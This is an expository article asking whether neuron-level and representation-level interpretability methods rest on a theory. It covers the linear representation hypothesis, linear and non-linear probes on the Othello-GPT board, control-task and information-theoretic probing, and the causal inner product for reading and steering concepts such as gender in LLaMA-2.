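# Do neuron-level and representation-level interpretability methods rest on a theory?

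## Neurons, directions and what would count as a theory of them

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a trained neural network. Developers write the training procedure, but training sets the network's internal numbers, so nobody knows at the outset what those numbers stand for. Researchers can record them while the network processes a sentence, use them to predict what the sentence is about, and overwrite some of them to see whether the output changes. Some researchers examine single neurons, while others examine patterns across many neurons and describe each pattern as a direction in a space.

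Researchers disagree about whether neuron-level or representation-level methods rest on a theory of how networks hold information. Veitch (2023), in *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, called the central idea behind representation-level methods "widely believed folk wisdom". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still described its core hypotheses as "not yet rigorously proven".

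### How a layer changes a vector

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, a vector h, for each token. Every layer computes two updates and adds them to h. The first comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens. The second comes from the feed-forward block, or MLP, which works on each token's vector separately. Leaving out a rescaling step called normalization, the layer computes:

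h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each layer adds to the vector, so the vector after any layer equals the starting vector plus everything added up to that point. This running total is called the residual stream.

The neurons sit in the feed-forward block. Each has a list of input weights w, a single number b called the bias, and an output vector v. The neuron multiplies each entry of h′ by the matching weight, sums the products, adds the bias, and passes the result through a non-linear function. The simplest such function, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. What comes out is the neuron's activation a, and the block adds a copy of v, scaled by a, to the stream:

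a = ReLU(w · h′ + b), and the neuron's contribution is a × v

For example, if the stream has only two entries, h′ = (3, 1), and a neuron has w = (1, −1), b = −1 and v = (0, 2), the sum is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. The activation is therefore 1, and the neuron moves the stream from (3, 1) to (3, 3). If the stream were (1, 1) instead, the sum would be −1, the activation would be 0, and the neuron would contribute nothing. A real block has thousands of neurons in parallel, typically many more than the stream has entries. In some newer models, such as Llama 3, each neuron has a second set of input weights that acts as a gate, but it still produces one number and scales one output vector.

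### Axes and other directions

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and their activations are (5, 0) on one sentence and (0, 3.75) on another. Someone who inspects the neurons one at a time will conclude that the sentences have nothing in common. But they have the same value along the direction (0.6, 0.8). We find how far an activation lies along that direction by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, which gives 0.6 × 5 = 3 for the first sentence and 0.8 × 3.75 = 3 for the second. A neuron is a direction that runs along a coordinate axis, here (1, 0) or (0, 1), and there are infinitely many other directions in two dimensions.

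The non-linearity nevertheless gives a reason to look at the axes first. Suppose the two numbers are (3, −4) before ReLU acts. ReLU turns them into (3, 0). Rotating the vector a quarter turn first gives (4, 3), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back then gives (3, −4) instead of (3, 0). The result depends on the direction of the axes because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call such a coordinate system a privileged basis in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study from the AI company Anthropic that gave the field much of its vocabulary. A privileged basis makes features (loosely, properties of the input) somewhat more likely to line up with neurons, but does not guarantee that they do.

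The residual stream lacks this structure. If one multiplies the stream by a rotation matrix Q and every matrix W that reads from it by the inverse of Q, the two cancel, because hQQ⁻¹W = hW. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) confirms this numerically to about fourteen decimal places. The one possible obstacle is normalization, which *ARO* (2026) addresses for RMSNorm, a common form that divides a vector by its overall size. Rotation leaves that size unchanged, so the whole model computes exactly the same function as long as one applies the same rotation everywhere from the first embedding to the final output matrix. As far as the architecture goes, the 412th coordinate of a residual stream is therefore an arbitrary direction.

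Measurements on trained models mostly agree. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares transformers of the same architecture from separate training runs, up to the size of Pythia-70m, a small open model. A list of directions learned from one run describes the activations of another run worse than a constant guess would. After a single rotation, the same list accounts for 85 to 99 percent of their variance in Pythia, and the rotation looks like a random draw from all possible rotations. Training can still make individual coordinates distinctive. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that a privileged basis emerges in practice, an effect attributed to Adam, the usual training algorithm, whose updates depend on the choice of coordinates. Some forms of normalization also multiply each coordinate by its own learned factor.

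### An older dispute about units and concepts

An earlier form of the choice between neurons and directions appears in *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986), which describes two ways for a network to represent a set of entities. In a local representation, each entity has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many entities. The paper grants that the local scheme is easier to understand but argues that the distributed scheme uses the hardware more efficiently and generalizes without extra machinery. For example, when a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, many of its connections change slightly. Because the patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas overlap, its predictions about gorillas change too. Patterns at right angles to one another would prevent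 harmful spillover between unrelated items, but they would also prevent this useful generalization.

In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) called the activity of a single unit a subsymbol, and took it to correspond to a feature finer-grained than the concepts people consciously use. An ordinary concept would involve a great many subsymbols, so on this view nobody should expect to find a single neuron for "dog" in a network.

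In much early work on image networks, researchers looked for such neurons anyway. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) connects that work to the "neuron doctrine" of neuroscience, which holds that the individual neuron is the structural and functional unit of the nervous system. Researchers then kept finding polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues count these findings as support for the older theory of distributed representation.

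"Distributed" is a relative term, however. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto define it as a many-to-many relation between two kinds of description, such as concepts and neurons, and compare it to calling an object "moving". A property can involve thousands of neurons and still have a single direction of its own, making it distributed with respect to neurons but local with respect to directions. The main hypothesis in present-day interpretability is that networks work this way.

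### The linear representation hypothesis

In the version of Elhage and colleagues, a network represents features as directions in activation space. If features 1, 2, 3 and so on are present with strengths f₁, f₂, f₃, and their directions are W₁, W₂, W₃, then the activation is

f₁W₁ + f₂W₂ + f₃W₃ + …

Only this last step has to be linear. The network may use any amount of non-linear computation to work out from the raw text whether a sentence is sarcastic. The hypothesis is about the format in which the network stores the result.

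In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) searched Google Scholar for the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" and found two new papers in 2022, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. A substantial fraction of the work they reviewed assumes the hypothesis to justify a linear method, without testing it.

*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes two forms of the hypothesis that the features a network uses are directions. In the weak form, some or many of the features are directions, while in the strong form all or the vast majority are. Smith regarded the weak form as well supported and the strong form as much more speculative. Looking for one given concept along a line requires only that this concept be linear. Understanding a model by cataloguing its directions requires the strong form, because the catalogue would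 miss anything the model stores in another format.

Lee and colleagues object that the weak form can hardly be wrong, because when a feature turns out not to be linear, a defender can reply that it was never one of the "some". The strong form looks easier to refute, because a single counterexample disproves "all". But a single counterexample can't refute the softer wording, "the vast majority", which also appears in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), until somebody says how to count features.

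Counting features requires a definition, and researchers have not agreed on one. Elhage and colleagues considered three and wrote with one of them in mind, that features are what the neurons of a sufficiently large network would correspond to. This definition already assumes something about the format in which networks represent features. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept's presence and has a causal effect on its expression, so a structure that only predicts the concept would not count. The word "linear" is also ambiguous. According to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), some researchers mean that each feature occupies a single line, while others mean that features add and scale: two features together give the sum of their vectors, and twice the feature gives twice the vector. A line on which position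 encodes a city's longitude would fit the first meaning but not the second, because 60 degrees east is not twice as much of anything as 30 degrees east.

A second hypothesis, which usually accompanies the first, is that networks use superposition, meaning that they store more features than the space has dimensions. In superposition, each feature has a direction nearly at right angles to the others, so the features interfere with each other to some extent.

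### Decoding information and using it

Lee and colleagues also find that the literature conflates two claims about a feature. The first is about formation, the path from input to activation. For a given model, location in the model, set of inputs and error tolerance, a feature is linearly represented if some linear formula, Wh + b, predicts it from the activation h with an average error within the tolerance. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained on recorded activations. The second claim is about use, the path from activation to output. It holds if editing the activation changes the output in the way the hypothesis predicts, so testing it requires an intervention.

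A probe can detect a feature that has no effect on the model's output. Suppose the stream has two entries, and the second is 1 for French text and 0 for everything else. If everything downstream gives that entry a weight of zero, a probe will detect French perfectly, but editing the entry will never change what the model writes.

Probe scores need interpreting even as evidence of formation. A powerful probe may learn the task from its own training examples, and so score well even when the activations lack the relevant structure. A linear probe can also miss structure that is encoded non-linearly. Lee and colleagues cite work from 2021 in which a non-linear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear ones.

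The direction along which a network writes a feature may not be the best direction for reading it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the linear representation hypothesis into a claim about how activations embed features and a claim about whether a linear decoder can recover them. They prove that the two directions can be almost perpendicular. Suppose a network writes "French" as (1, 10) and a second feature as (0, 1). The first entry alone then gives the exact strength of "French", so the reading direction is (1, 0), about 84 degrees from the writing direction. A researcher who adds (1, 0) to the stream to increase "French" adds one unit of it but also removes ten units of the other feature. The discrepancy largely disappears if all the vectors involved have lengths close to one, which researchers need to check in a given model.

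### Three tests for a theory

A technique can be useful without a theory behind it. Tide tables helped ships into port before anyone had a law of gravitation. A theory would add three things to interpretability, and an account may supply one without the others.

A theory of neurons and directions should predict which feature researchers will find, where in the network they will find it and what shape its representation will have, precisely enough for the result to contradict the prediction. The formula of Lee and colleagues, which specifies the model, location, feature and inputs, shows what a testable statement looks like. But anyone can fill in such a formula by guessing, and many guesses will be right. A theory would have to supply the entries, including the cases in which a linear probe should fail.

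A theory should explain why training produces the representations researchers find. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, without specifying that features be represented as directions. An explanation would show how the objective, the data and the architecture lead to that form of representation. Elhage and colleagues sketch an argument of this type. They reason that networks consist mostly of linear operations, so a linear format is the natural one for later layers to use. The same argument would have to account for the exceptions. Lee and colleagues list as an open problem why a feature is represented linearly in one model, layer or dataset and not in another.

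Finally, a theory should justify the step from a method's result to a claim about the model. For example, a researcher might find that a probe is right 99 percent of the time and claim that the model represents the property, but philosophers have their own criteria for when "represents" applies. A researcher might also find that adding a vector makes the model refuse requests. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding from this that the vector is the model's whole representation of refusal, because there may be other structures with a causal role that nobody has identified. A theory justifies the step if it specifies the conditions under which the claim follows from the result, and if a researcher can check those conditions in the model being studied.

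## Reading an Othello board with a linear probe

Researchers who probe a language model for sarcasm or political bias have no independent record of what its activations ought to contain. A board game avoids part of this problem, because the rules determine the state of the board after any sequence of moves. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's color, and the trapped discs then flip to that color. A disc can change color many times, so its current color depends on later moves as well as the move that placed it.

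In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The model has eight layers, a residual stream of 512 numbers and one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. It was trained only to predict the next move and never received the rules or a picture of the board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent for an untrained copy. To check for memorization, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it, and the error rate was still only 0.02 percent.

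Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20.4 percent of squares at every layer. On an untrained network they misclassified 27 to 29 percent, so training the network seemed to have helped very little. Probes with one hidden layer of ReLU units had error rates as low as 1.7 percent, compared with about 26 percent on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network does represent the board, but in a way that "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

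They also tested whether the network uses this information. They picked one disc, adjusted the activations step by step until the non-linear probe reported the opposite color, and let the network continue, repeating the adjustment at each later layer. If the edited board had N legal moves, they compared these with the network's top N predictions and counted the mismatches. The network averaged 2.68 errors without the edits and 0.12 with them. On boards that no legal game can reach, the edits reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06, so the network wasn't simply recalling positions from training.

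### Mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same trained network but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), rather than by whether it was black or white. Nanda had first reported the result in a blog post, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*.

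The linear probes for color classified 62.2 to 75.0 percent of squares correctly, depending on the layer. Linear probes that labeled squares "mine," "yours" or "empty" were correct on 90.9 percent at layer 0, 99 percent at layer 4 and 99.6 percent at layer 6, with layers numbered 0 to 7. The best non-linear color probe reached 98.7 percent.

A linear probe also makes editing simpler. To turn a disc from "yours" into "mine", the researchers added the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream x at each layer:

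x′ = x + α × (direction for "mine" on that square)

The number α sets the size of the push. The average number of errors in the predicted moves fell from 2.72 to 0.10. Pushing along the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. The older method, which needs repeated adjustments, left averages of 0.12 and 0.11 errors on the same two tests. The push worked only when the researchers applied it at enough layers, possibly because later layers can still use unedited information from earlier ones.

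The network's attention gives separate evidence for the new labels. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves and others that attend only to the opponent's. They also found directions corresponding to whether the latest move had flipped a given disc. Subtracting such a direction reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49, less than editing the board directly did.

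### Why a linear probe fails on color

Let t be 1 when white is about to move and 0 when black is. Let m be 1 when a disc belongs to the player about to move and 0 when it belongs to the opponent. The disc is black when exactly one of t and m is 1, a relation called exclusive-or.

| White to move (t) | Disc is "mine" (m) | Color of the disc | Score the probe needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | white | γ < 0 |
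| 0 | 1 | black | α + γ > 0 |
| 1 | 0 | black | β + γ > 0 |
| 1 | 1 | white | α + β + γ < 0 |

Suppose the activation has one direction for m and another for t, and holds nothing else about the disc's color. Any linear probe then computes a score αm + βt + γ and classifies the disc as black when the score is positive. The last column lists the condition the score must meet in each row. Adding the first and last conditions gives α + β + 2γ < 0, but adding the two middle ones gives α + β + 2γ > 0. No choice of α, β and γ satisfies both inequalities, so every linear probe gets at least one row wrong.

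About 53 percent of the squares in Li and colleagues' data are empty, so a probe that identified every empty square but guessed each disc's color at random would score about 76 percent. Linear color probes score about the same, which fits this account.

A probe with two hidden ReLU units can compute the color, because ReLU(m + t) − 2 × ReLU(m + t − 1) equals 0, 1, 1 and 0 on the four rows. The non-linear probes could therefore have computed the colors from "mine" and the turn. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the more general worry that the probe, rather than the model, computed the board in the first experiment. The same probes failed on the untrained network, so they did not compute the whole board on their own. But they may well have done the last step, converting ownership to color.

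The proof assumes that the activation holds no other information about color. If the network had computed the exclusive-or and stored the result along a separate direction, a linear probe would have read the color easily. The probe's failure is therefore evidence about how this network stores the board. Storing the board as "mine" and "yours" also suits the task, because the rule for legal moves is then the same for both players instead of needing separate versions for black and white.

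### A success for the hypothesis, or a rescue?

Nanda and colleagues take the result to show that the linear representation hypothesis has "real predictive power". On this reading, a published non-linear representation seemed to contradict the hypothesis, so anyone who trusted the hypothesis had a reason to suspect the labels. They found one simple relabeling that works for all 64 squares. Adding the new directions also changed the predicted moves in the right way, which high probe accuracy does not guarantee.

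The opposing reading is that a defender can look for new labels after every failure. Nanda and colleagues themselves illustrate this problem with an example from physics. A network that calculates gravity might have a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One researcher could call this a non-linear representation of distance, and another a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder". Lee and colleagues also use the Othello case to show that whether a representation counts as linear depends on the choice of feature.

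Unlimited relabeling would indeed empty the hypothesis of content, since one can always define a feature as whatever a given direction measures. The Othello labels are better than that. Anyone can work out "mine" and "yours" from the game without looking at the network, so the probes could have failed, as the color probes did. And the color result still stands: the specific claim that this network represents disc color linearly is false. The strong form of the hypothesis survives only if color is not among the features the network uses. That is plausible in Othello, where legal moves depend on ownership alone, but the argument comes from the rules of the game and not from the hypothesis. (Whether the hypothesis is falsifiable in general is a question for a later section.)

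The hypothesis predicted that the encoding would be linear, but not that it would be in terms of mine and yours. Nanda and colleagues call the mine/yours encoding sensible "in hindsight". With a theory of how training shapes representations, they might have derived it beforehand from the symmetry of the rules. They suggest, much as Elhage and colleagues do, that linear representations arise because later layers can easily read them, and leave a full explanation to future work.

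### What a probe's accuracy shows

The suspicion that a probe does the work itself is older than the Othello experiments. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the early language model ELMo. For comparison they built a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always carry tag 12, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. Since the tags have no linguistic meaning, a probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. They defined selectivity as the difference between the two scores:

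selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on parts of speech and 71.2 percent on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 percent on parts of speech and 92.8 percent on the control, for a selectivity of 4.5. Its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about the representation, because it could learn almost any assignment of tags to words. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

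Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to the question behind this work. If probing measures how much information a representation R holds about a property T, the natural quantity is the mutual information, which is the uncertainty about T minus the uncertainty that remains once R is known:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

The network computes R from the sentence S, and by the data-processing inequality, no computation on S can add information about T. So I(T; R) cannot exceed I(T; S). If different sentences always produce different activations, one could in principle recover the sentence from R, so the two quantities are equal and a layer holds exactly as much information about grammar as the raw text, whatever the network has learned. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that there is no difference between a probe learning a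 task and a representation encoding it. They recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex, because it gives the tightest estimate of the information. They also object that selectivity penalizes memorization, which is part of knowing a language.

The objection applies fully to Othello. The list of moves determines the board, so all the information about the board is present before the first layer. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert "black" into "mine" or "yours" and back, so the two labelings carry the same information. Yet linear probes score about 75 percent on the black/white labels and 99 percent on the mine/yours labels, so the difference in scores doesn't measure the amount of information.

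Pimentel and colleagues suggest that researchers really want to measure ease of extraction, but they leave the term undefined. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) defines it as how much an observer with stated prior beliefs and a limited number of examples can learn about T from R. By this measure, processing can add information, because it can make a pattern easier to learn. With unlimited examples, the measure approaches ordinary mutual information if the observer's hypotheses include the true one. Otherwise, it approaches the information available to a restricted family of predictors. For linear predictors, the Othello network provides plenty of information about ownership and much less about color.

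The answer now depends on the family of predictors, and the researcher has to justify that choice. The architecture gives one reason to choose linear predictors. A neuron also starts by computing a weighted sum of the residual stream, so a linear probe is a reasonable model of what information the next layer can use, though not of which information it actually uses.

Even a good linear probe does not show that a feature has one direction. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, point out that a probe tests only whether a flat boundary separates the classes. In 46 image models, they compared the change in activation from "two" to "three" across handwritten digits, fingers, dots and spheres. Every model had a consistent direction for the change within each kind of image, but the directions for different kinds agreed better than chance in only 46.9 percent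 of comparisons.

Researchers still use control tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to a case where an activation's position in a chain of reasoning might reveal the answer. It shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, and all 50 probes in its main results beat this control. Barez and colleagues present high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether random labels guarantee that the representation contains nothing helpful, because its probe scored 74.48 percent on a control task even though other tests suggested that the probe was learning little by itself.

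Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, uses a different baseline: how well can one predict the property from simple facts about the input, without the network? He calls this score the floor. The ceiling is the best score possible from the full input, and the result of interest is the share of the gap between them that the probe covers:

share = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

This baseline can change how a published result looks. Probes on the chat model Llama-2-Chat identify a user's age, gender, education and social class with 94 to 98 percent accuracy, but a classifier that uses only the wording of the conversations reaches 92 to 98 percent. Those scores don't show that the model has a representation of its user, though they don't rule one out. For Othello, Garg built a floor from who placed each disc and when, ignoring all flips. In percentages, with his own probes:

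| Probe | Accuracy | Floor | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color, linear | 74 | 80 | below the floor |
| Color, non-linear | 89 | 80 | 45 |
| Mine/yours, linear | 99 | 81 | 92 |

The linear color probe is less accurate than a baseline that gives each disc the color of the player who placed it and ignores flips. The mine/yours probe captures nearly all of the accuracy that accounting for flips would add to this baseline. A stronger baseline that approximated the flips would reduce the share each probe captures, but the difference between the two linear probes is large.

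### Othello networks since 2023

Other researchers have repeated and extended the finding. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) edited the linear board at individual layers and found that the board affects the predicted move at some of them. The network appears to develop and use the board about halfway through its layers. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), linear boards appear even in transformers with one layer and one attention head. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs, including Llama 2 and Mistral, on the game. The models learned very similar board features, which Yuan and Søgaard matched across models with up to 99 percent accuracy without labeled examples.

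Separate linear probes for each square treat "mine on C4" and "mine on D4" as unrelated directions, although they share the concept "mine". *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) therefore uses probes that represent the square and the disc's owner as separate parts. *MetaOthello* (2026) trains networks on games with several sets of rules, under which the same moves can lead to different boards, and again uses linear probes and vector addition.

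The board representation does not explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues expected the network to complete the board first and then choose legal moves. But from about the middle of the game onward, the correct moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing the board in these late positions still works, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so they suspect that the network has more than one way of finding legal moves. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) finds that the network is also less reliable late in the game, with the total probability it gives to illegal moves rising to 7.1 percent by move 58.

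Training data also matters. Li and colleagues trained a second network on about 112,000 championship games, in which experts played to win. Its top prediction was illegal 5.17 percent of the time, and even non-linear probes got at least 9.4 percent of squares wrong. According to Cao and colleagues, Vafa and colleagues later found that a network trained on championship games may predict a move after one sequence but not after another that leads to the same board. When Vafa and colleagues replaced even a small fraction of the network's moves with other legal ones, most of the resulting games were invalid. Cao and colleagues conclude that a network can have a nearly perfectly decodable board and still rely on memorized regularities in its training games. *MetaOthello* reports that researchers have converged on defining a world model as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct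 the hidden state, here the board. A network can meet that definition and still fail the tests of Vafa and colleagues, which require it to respond the same way whenever the board is the same.

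## The king and queen direction: what has been proved about linear concepts

The Othello directions came out of experiments. For concepts that separate one word from another, such as the gender difference between "king" and "queen", researchers have also proved theorems. This work goes back to word vectors, the lists of numbers by which a language model represents words. As Lee and colleagues recount, Mikolov and colleagues found in 2013 that the vectors of a recurrent network approximately satisfied

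king − queen ≈ man − woman

If this holds, adding a single gender vector turns "king" into "queen" and "man" into "woman". Researchers test such regularities with analogies of the form "a is to b as c is to what?" They compute b − a + c and choose the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to it. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, reportedly scored 75 percent on such analogies. It scored below 30 percent on BATS, a larger collection from 2016. So the regularity holds for only some relations between words and fails for many.

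### Log-odds at the last layer

A present-day language model turns its final activation h into probabilities with a function called softmax. Every word y in the vocabulary has an output vector u(y), also called its unembedding, and

P(y) = exp(h · u(y)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(h · u(y)) over the whole vocabulary, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Dividing the probability of "queen" by that of "king" cancels Z, and taking the logarithm gives

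log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · (u(queen) − u(king))

The left side is called the log-odds of "queen" over "king". Adding a vector v to h changes the log-odds by exactly v · (u(queen) − u(king)) for any text. For example, if u(queen) − u(king) = (2, 0) and v = (0.5, 3), the log-odds rise by 1, so the odds grow by a factor of about 2.7.

The difference between any two words has a direction at the last layer. This follows from algebra alone, so it holds for "queen" and "carburetor" as well as for "queen" and "king", and it holds in an untrained network. Finding out whether different pairs share a direction requires an experiment. If u(woman) − u(man) is parallel to u(queen) − u(king), then the log-odds of "woman" over "man" are a fixed multiple of the log-odds of "queen" over "king" in every context. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, also prove the converse, that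 if the ratio is the same in every context, the two differences are parallel, apart from components that never affect the output.

The geometric claim is therefore equivalent to a claim about next-word probabilities. The exact version is almost certainly false, so the shared direction can only be approximate. For example, after "The most powerful piece in chess is the", a good model should give "queen" a much higher probability than "king", but nothing in the sentence makes "woman" comparably more likely than "man".

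### Reading a concept and steering it

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three things that researchers mean when they call a concept linear:

- **Subspace:** the differences between paired words, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", all point the same way.
- **Measurement:** a linear probe can predict the concept from the activation.
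- **Intervention:** adding a suitable vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

A "concept" here is anything that one can change in isolation, and each concept is specified by pairs of words that differ only in that respect. Such concepts are distinctions that people can articulate, and Veitch noted in his talk that they need no special status inside the model.

For the last layer, measurement follows from the subspace property and the softmax equation. If all the gender pairs share a direction g, then h · g gives the log-odds for each pair, up to a positive factor that depends on the pair. A trained probe can find a different direction. For example, if the French texts in its training data were mostly about men, it could learn to treat French as evidence of maleness, whereas g depends only on the word pairs.

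Intervention is harder, because the added vector has to leave other concepts unchanged. Suppose the gender pairs differ by (1, 0) and the English–French pairs by (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises the log-odds of both the female word and the French word by 1. Adding (1, −1) raises the log-odds of the female word by 1 and leaves those of the French word unchanged. In this model, the direction for steering gender, (1, −1), is 45 degrees away from the direction for reading it, (1, 0). Park and colleagues prove that, in general, a steering direction must have a positive dot product with the reading direction of its own concept and a zero dot product with that of every "causally separable" concept, meaning one that can vary freely alongside it. Gender and language are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" fill all four combinations, whereas English-to-French and English-to-Russian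 are not separable.

### Why cosines depend on the coordinates

Researchers often compare concept vectors by their cosines, and Veitch gave such comparisons as the reason to care about linear representations. But the model's outputs do not determine these cosines. Multiplying the first coordinate of every final activation by 10 and dividing the first coordinate of every output vector by 10 can change the cosines, but it preserves the dot products between activations and output vectors, and therefore every probability. This change could be made in many real models, because their last normalization step already multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor.

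A steering vector is a difference between activations, so its first coordinate grows tenfold. A probe has to give the same reading as before on the rescaled activations, so its first coordinate shrinks tenfold:

| | Original coordinates | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector v | (1, 1) | (10, 1) |
| Probe w | (1, 1) | (0.1, 1) |
| Dot product w · v | 2 | 2 |
| Cosine between w and v | 1 | 0.20 |

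The steering vector changes the probe's reading by the same amount, w · v, in both columns. The cosine between w and v falls from 1 to 0.2, although the model computes the same function. Rescaling also changes the cosine between two steering vectors. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but rescaling turns them into (10, 1) and (10, −1), which have a cosine of 0.98.

If an invertible matrix A changes activations from h to Ah, then a steering vector v becomes Av and a probe w becomes A⁻ᵀw, the inverse transpose of A applied to w. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, prove that no rule for converting probes into steering vectors works in all coordinate systems. The conversion requires choosing an inner product, a rule for multiplying two vectors that defines lengths and angles. The ordinary dot product is one such rule, and for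 a suitable matrix M, v · Mw is another. They conclude that "linear representation" covers a family of claims that differ in which changes of coordinates they are supposed to hold under.

How much a model's internal vectors can be transformed without changing its output depends on where they are in the network. Inside an attention head, query vectors are multiplied by key vectors, so a matching change to the keys can undo any invertible linear change to the queries. The angles between queries can therefore change while the model computes the same function. In the residual stream, RMSNorm allows only rotations, which preserve angles. Angles there could reflect meaning, but the architecture doesn't guarantee that they do.

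### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues choose an inner product that puts separable concepts at right angles. In the example with gender and language, this requires a matrix M with (1, 0) · M(1, 1) = 0. The matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2) works, and it also turns the reading direction for gender, (1, 0), into the steering direction, (1, −1). Park and colleagues prove that this happens for every concept, so under a "causal inner product" one vector serves for both reading and steering. The proof assumes that the model has enough separable concepts for their directions to span the whole space, which takes thousands of concepts in a large model.

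Nobody can list thousands of concepts and solve for M, so Park and colleagues add an assumption about vocabulary. They assume that a randomly chosen word's value on one separable concept should be uncorrelated with its value on another. Learning that the word is French, for instance, should reveal little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This assumption narrows M to a family with one free number per dimension of the space. They say they have no principle for setting these numbers, and they set them all to 1, which makes M the inverse of the covariance matrix of the output vectors. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on this geometry, starting from the coordinates in which reading and steering vectors coincide.

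The theory was tested on LLaMA-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using 27 concepts. For each word pair, the test compared the difference between the two words' vectors with the average difference over the concept's other pairs. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, the pairs lined up much better than 100,000 random word pairs. The French–Spanish direction, computed from single words, separated passages of French Wikipedia from passages of Spanish Wikipedia, while the male–female direction did not. In steering tests, adding the gender vector raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" but left those of "King" over "king" about the same. For the prompt "Long live the", adding a large enough multiple of the vector made "queen" the most likely next word and moved "king" out of the top five.

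The method covers only concepts that pairs of single tokens can express. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* (Golechha et al., 2024) points out that it is unclear how to define sycophancy or truthfulness this way. Even a good pair can be ambiguous, since "king" and "queen" differ in first letter and playing-card rank as well as in gender.

### Right angles without meaning

Park and colleagues also reported that most of the 27 concept directions are nearly at right angles under their inner product, with sensible exceptions. For example, the direction for capitalization overlaps with several language directions, perhaps because German capitalizes all nouns. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "animal". They predicted that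 the vector for "animal" would be at right angles to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal", and found this in the open model Gemma-2B.

Golechha and colleagues ran the same code on categories that should not have this geometry. They made five nonsense categories of about 100 unrelated objects each and found the same right angles. The directions for joy and sadness were also nearly perpendicular, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. The pattern appeared even after they replaced Gemma's output vectors with random ones.

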